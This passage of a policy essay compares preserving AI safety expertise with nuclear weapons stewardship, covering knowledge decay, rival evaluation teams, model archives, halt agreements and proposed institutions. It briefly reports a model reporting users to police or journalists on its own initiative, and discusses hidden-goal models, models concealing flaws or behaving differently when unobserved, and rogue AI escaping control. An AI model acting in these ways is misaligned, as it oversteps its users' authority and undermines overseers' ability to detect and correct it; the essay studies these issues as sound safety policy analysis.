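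The President and the military need a judgment on the warheads every year. An AI company needs a safety judgment whenever it releases a model, which may be several times a year. That more frequent need could support more safety staff than the annual assessment does, but the company also profits from a favorable judgment, and outside testing depends on the company's consent.

That consent may not last. Egan and colleagues report that one leading developer received legal advice against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results could expose it to lawsuits or regulation. Developers that publish bad results can also look more dangerous than competitors that publish nothing. Weapons laboratory directors cannot avoid the question this way, because the law requires them to answer it.

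### How fast expertise would decay

Because AI changes so quickly, a team of safety experts could lose most of its useful knowledge before a program like stewardship started. If each year a fraction *q* of the staff leave and a fraction *d* of what the remaining staff know goes out of date, the share of the original expertise left after *t* years is ((1 − *q*)(1 − *d*))^*t*.

If 5 percent of a weapons laboratory's staff leave each year and 1 percent of its knowledge becomes outdated, the laboratory keeps 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent, of its expertise from one year to the next and loses half in about 11 years. If 20 percent of an AI safety team's staff leave each year and 30 percent of its knowledge becomes outdated, the team keeps 0.80 × 0.70, or 56 percent, and loses half in about 1.2 years.

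| Invented case | Staff who leave each year | Knowledge that dates each year | Kept after one year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratory | 5% | 1% | 94% | 11 years |
| AI safety team | 20% | 30% | 56% | 1.2 years |
| AI safety team that nobody leaves | 0% | 30% | 70% | 1.9 years |
| AI safety team while development is halted | 20% | 5% | 76% | 2.5 years |

The weapons laboratory loses expertise mostly through departures, so it makes sense to concentrate on recruiting and mentoring. In the AI team, more than half of the loss occurs because the knowledge of people who stay goes out of date. Even if no one left, the team would lose half its original expertise in about two years without further learning, so preserving expertise would require constant retraining on new models.

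Long apprenticeships would also make less sense in AI safety. Under these assumptions, someone finishing a ten-year apprenticeship could still use about 4 percent of what they learned in the first year, compared with about 91 percent in the weapons laboratory.

However, experts are easier to replace when their knowledge goes out of date quickly. If a newcomer learns at a steady pace while 30 percent of their knowledge becomes outdated each year, after three years they have about two-thirds of the most they could ever accumulate. An AI safety team can therefore recover from the loss of a veteran much faster than Los Alamos could.

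Nobody has measured these rates, and a single rate would not fit all knowledge. A technique that exposes one model's weakness may not work on the next. But the habit of distrusting a result that looks too clean, or of asking whether a model has recognized the test, probably stays useful for a whole career. Apprenticeship is the best way to teach such habits, and they are the expertise an AI safety institute could most plausibly preserve the way the weapons laboratories preserved design judgment.

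### What could still transfer

**Rival teams** should work at least as well for AI as they did for weapons, since AI has more than two possible rivals. Egan and colleagues describe a case from 2025, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 often tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists if prompts encouraged it to take the initiative. The company was criticized. Other people then tested competing models and found that several sometimes did the same. If no one outside Anthropic had looked, the public might have gone on thinking that the problem was peculiar to its model.

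Rival teams need similar access to be useful. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. A team that can only question a finished model would miss problems that show up in the training records. Rival teams can also make the same mistakes, as Livermore and Los Alamos do, especially if they all learned their methods at the same few companies.

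**Scheduled assessments** would need a different timetable, because an AI company would probably replace a model in the time one nuclear assessment takes. It would be better to tie each model's assessment to its release and to assess the evaluators separately every year. Their director would have to tell the head of government every year which dangers the staff could still detect and which they no longer understood. This would make it harder for the director to hide a gradual loss of skill.

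Archives could preserve AI systems far better than they preserved Fogbank. A large model may consist of a trillion numbers, which at two bytes each would fit on a two-terabyte disk. The copy would be exact, although someone would also have to keep the software that runs it. Companies should also keep the training data, logs and failed runs, because nobody can know in advance which will matter, just as the makers of Fogbank did not know which feature of their process mattered.

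*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026), a paper about national laboratories, recommends keeping records of failures for another reason. If the laboratories record what went wrong when AI systems worked on their own, they can later use that evidence to decide how much independence to allow the systems.

An archive of old models would also be useful for testing students. A teacher could repeatedly rerun an old experiment on an archived model with one detail changed and see whether a student predicts the difference, which nobody can do with an old nuclear test.

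The archive would be worth stealing, though. CSIS says OpenAI has reported intrusions aimed at sensitive details of its model designs. Records of how evaluators catch misbehaving models also need protection, because new models may learn from them. Generous and colleagues compare the current practice of training AI on public discussions of these methods to giving an adversary one's war plans. Protecting these records conflicts with Kokotajlo's wish for openness, so an institute would probably have to publish its general methods and keep some of its tests secret.

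Safety researchers could also practice on models that have been given a deliberate flaw. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams that did not know the goal to investigate the model. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could question the model but not inspect its weights or training data, did not.

In an exercise of this kind, the organizers know the answer and the trainees do not, so a trainee can be plainly wrong, an experience weapons designers lost when testing ended. Such exercises are also affordable, since small models cost far less to build than the companies' best ones. But a trainee who finds a planted flaw in a small model may still miss one that arose by accident in a larger model, particularly if the larger model is hiding it. DARHT's mock pits have a similar limitation, because the metal in them is not plutonium.

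### Could AI systems hold the expertise?

A trained model can do things that nobody has written instructions for. If a model became good at safety research, storing it would be like keeping a weapons designer who never retired and whom the laboratory could copy at will. That would solve much of the problem that MacKenzie and Spinardi described. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that automating safety research was the goal of OpenAI's disbanded Superalignment team and is a focus of Anthropic's alignment team.

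A stored AI researcher would go out of date like a human one, and someone would have to retrain it on newer models. A more serious difficulty is that people would need to trust it. Scher and colleagues argue that handing alignment research to AI systems works only if the systems are trying to help, or if people can get useful work out of ones that are not. They doubt that anyone could be confident of either. They concede that the plan might work for a sufficiently cautious developer, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

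Their objection matters less if people can check the results easily. A software flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. But if an AI researcher reports that a new model has no hidden goals, a person can confirm this only by repeating much of the investigation. Likewise, at the weapons laboratories, finding a defect is more convincing than failing to find one.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* distinguishes candidate knowledge, which AI may make easy to produce, from trusted knowledge, which still needs controlled experiments and accountable people. Scientists would have to notice when an AI system "has framed the wrong problem" or claimed more than its evidence supports. The paper therefore recommends that laboratories keep apprenticeships in which young scientists work directly with instruments, failed analyses and hard decisions.

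An institute whose AI systems were good at research might need fewer human experts, but those experts would have to be experienced. The AI systems would also do much of the junior work that gives people experience, as Thom Mason of Los Alamos feared would happen in physics. The institute would therefore have to pay some people to do work that AI could do faster, just so that they could learn.

### If governments agreed to halt development

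The steps needed to preserve AI safety expertise would depend on what happens to AI development. An agreed halt would most resemble the end of US nuclear testing in 1992, because one of the field's most informative activities would stop while existing systems stayed in use.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of more capable AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned anyone from training a model with more than about 10^24 calculations. Training that used between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would also restrict research that could make AI more capable, but people could keep using today's systems. The halt might last decades. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by one of the people behind the proposal, cites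 past limits on nuclear testing as a precedent.

This agreement would need preserved expertise even more than the end of testing did. The coalition might lift the restrictions only once alignment research was a strong field with a record of solving problems over several years. If the field withered during the halt, nobody could meet that condition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly says that a halt could end once people had justified confidence that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Providing that confidence would require people with the necessary expertise.

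*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause would damage AI safety research, because early alignment researchers, who relied on theory, learned very little that helps with modern systems and may have misled each other. That would be a strong argument against a pause that left researchers with nothing to study. But the draft agreement would let them experiment on existing models, which is much more than weapons designers could do after the 1992 testing moratorium, when they could no longer explode even existing warheads.

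The researchers would still lack the most important experiment, a test of their safety methods on AI systems able to take over. Scher and colleagues expect AI systems to gain this ability at some point, and expect that a mistake then would be impossible to correct, so researchers would have "only one opportunity" to find out whether methods that had worked on weaker systems also worked on these. The gap is less worrying if AI systems will never have this ability, or will acquire it gradually enough for people to recover from mistakes. Weapons designers also have to extrapolate from small experiments to a full explosion, but their predecessors had already set off more than a thousand full explosions, while no one has ever safely run the kind of AI system that the halt would be meant to prevent.

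The people who preserved this expertise could also restart development. Safety researchers know how to draw out a model's full abilities, because they have to measure them, and how to train models, including ones that misbehave. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI research, and they want inspectors to interview these people to check for violations of the agreement. An institute that employed several hundred of them, with good computers and an archive of the best models, would be the easiest place in the world to break the agreement.

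The worry that preserved expertise could be used for new development is realistic. Congress paid the weapons laboratories to preserve design skills, and they are now using those skills on new warheads. Experiments at the National Ignition Facility and elsewhere support the development of warheads that could replace those on the country's 400 land-based missiles, according to Physics Today. A country that signed an AI agreement would wonder whether the other side's safety institute was keeping developers in reserve.

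Even safety research done in good faith could weaken the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year as methods improve. At that pace, in a little over four years a training run at the agreement's lower limit of 10^22 calculations could do what had required 10^24. They propose restricting research on such methods, but a safety team that found a better way to train a well-behaved model might well have found a better way to train any model.

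AI systems that do research would make this worse. If a system could automate much of AI development, the authors say, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new systems. An institute that had stored its expertise in such a system could not use the system without coming close to what the halt forbade.

Governments could reduce these dangers by staffing the institute jointly, so that American and Chinese researchers watched each other, or by allowing only research on archived models. Under either measure, the researchers would still have the knowledge. A middle option is to let development continue slowly. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China verify each other's restraint so that superintelligent AI arrives around 2040. Safety researchers would then keep getting new models to study, and there would be less need to preserve their expertise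 artificially.

That plan would also require the data centers that train the most advanced models to publish their training methods and alignment techniques, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Publishing would spread safety skills more widely than any institute could, but it would also help anyone who wanted to race ahead if the agreement collapsed.

A pause by the United States alone would be too short to need a program like stewardship. Scher and colleagues think it might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Experts would forget little in that time, although some might take other jobs.

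### If the race continues, or interest fades

If companies keep racing, the Cold War is the better comparison, because the laboratories then kept their skills by using them. Each new model lets safety researchers make predictions and check them. Expertise would probably grow, but mostly in the companies, and only in the areas they cared about.

Preventing a model from embarrassing a customer has commercial value, so companies would preserve that skill on their own. They have less reason to keep people who can recognize a rare biological danger, or who study whether a model behaves differently when nobody is watching. Those skills could disappear even during an AI boom, much as weapons manufacturing skills disappeared while the government was buying supercomputers for weapons designers.

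Government evaluators would have to keep working on the newest models. At the invented rates, a team that lost access for a year would keep only 56 percent of its original expertise. Regularly exchanging staff with companies would help, and the British institute has recruited its leaders partly this way. But evaluators who expect to return to a company may hesitate to criticize it.

The remaining case is that alignment turns out to be easy. Models would behave well for several years, and companies and governments would stop paying people to look for problems. The nearest comparison is Y-12 after the last order for Fogbank, when the skill of making it was lost because nobody had a reason to keep it.

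If AI safety were solved, it would be sensible to let some of the expertise go, since a society should not pay forever to guard against a solved problem. But it is hard to know when the problem has been solved. The Technology Policy Institute notes that "AI safety" means at least four different things to different groups. Whoever chooses the definition can influence when the problem counts as solved. *Strange Stability* (2026), an essay on nuclear-age lessons for technology policy, warns that industry insiders can steer policy by defining words such as "safety" and "alignment," and advises people to ask who benefits from the insiders' claims. A company might correctly announce that its models were aligned, in the sense that they followed customers' instructions, when nobody could yet tell whether the models were concealing anything.

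So far, many people want to work on AI safety. More than 3,700 applied for a 2026 policy program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. But they applied in a year of alarming incidents, and the program trains people in policy rather than in testing models.

If interest does fade, cheap measures might be enough. A government could keep the archive and pay a small team to examine a few practice models each year, much as Y-12 could have kept its pilot plant running.

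### The proposals for new institutions

Several groups proposed new institutions in 2025, though mainly to improve the government's knowledge of AI rather than to preserve expertise. Since the weapons laboratories survived largely because a president needed their judgment, it is worth asking who would need the judgment of each new body:

| Proposal | Yearly cost | Who would need its judgment |
|---|---|---|
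| New unit and computing center at the weapons laboratories | No figure | Defense and weapons officials |
| National AI Laboratory | A few tens of millions of dollars, or about $130 million for a full version | The Commerce Department |
| Enlarged CAISI | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | The President and the National Security Council |
| Better-funded CAISI | $59.2 million | Agencies across the government |

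Generous and colleagues focus on threats. They propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science," a large computing center where AI agents would search for new weapons and weaknesses before an adversary found them. They also propose a computer with no outside connection for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions, and teams ready to respond if a malicious system escaped human control.

The isolated computer could become something like the tunnels in Nevada, where staff practice on dangerous material and learn from surprises. The response teams would resemble the crews who keep the country able to resume nuclear testing. But the paper has no plan for training successors or keeping skills current. It also proposes a separate organization inside the laboratories, on the grounds that old habits and rules would slow the work. This may be true, but the laboratories' most valuable contribution to AI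 safety could be their habit of distrusting simulations, and staff in a separate unit would still have to learn it.

The AI Factory suits a race but would be hard to defend during a halt, because a center that generated thousands of ideas for weapons each week would look like a violation even if its purpose was defensive.

Like the weapons laboratories, the National AI Laboratory would be a federally funded research and development center, so a contractor could pay more than the civil service allows and give researchers the freedom to publish. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this would attract people who already leave companies for universities at much lower salaries. The small version would employ dozens of researchers and support staff. The memo compares the full version to an existing software institute with about 700 people.

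Such centers have recently taken about 18 months to set up. At the invented rates, a team that did no new work for 18 months would lose about 58 percent of its original expertise, so the laboratory would have to hire people who are still doing current work. The Commerce Department must also show that it has enough expertise to evaluate the new center, which is harder while its existing AI testing center has no permanent director and a very small staff. The new center would also have a conflict of interest, because it would help promote American AI exports while looking for dangers in American models. The weapons laboratories have a conflict of interest too, but they don't have to promote warhead sales.

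The enlarged CAISI would come closer to the annual assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes making CAISI's director the President's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to submit warnings to the daily intelligence briefing. CAISI would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a highly secure facility where they could examine the weights of companies' models. It would need an estimated 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 200,000 in one company's training cluster.

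The memo also asks Congress to authorize the center for five years, have congressional auditors review it after three, and commission the National Academies to judge its technical work. The Chiles Commission wanted the same kind of long commitment for weapons scientists. The proposal's main weakness is that the President would hear from the director chiefly in emergencies. Weapons directors have to report even when nothing seems wrong, and a yearly report on each major danger would be easy to add.

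Egan and colleagues ask for less money, $59.2 million, which is nearly six times the $10 million the center receives now. They expect the center to lead other agencies on AI risk. They also recommend regular reports to Congress and reviews after serious incidents, which would give evaluators a record to learn from. Their most useful proposal for preserving expertise is that officials prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case companies stop cooperating, which would cost almost nothing. Evaluators cannot stay in practice without models to evaluate, and under the voluntary system a company can withhold them.
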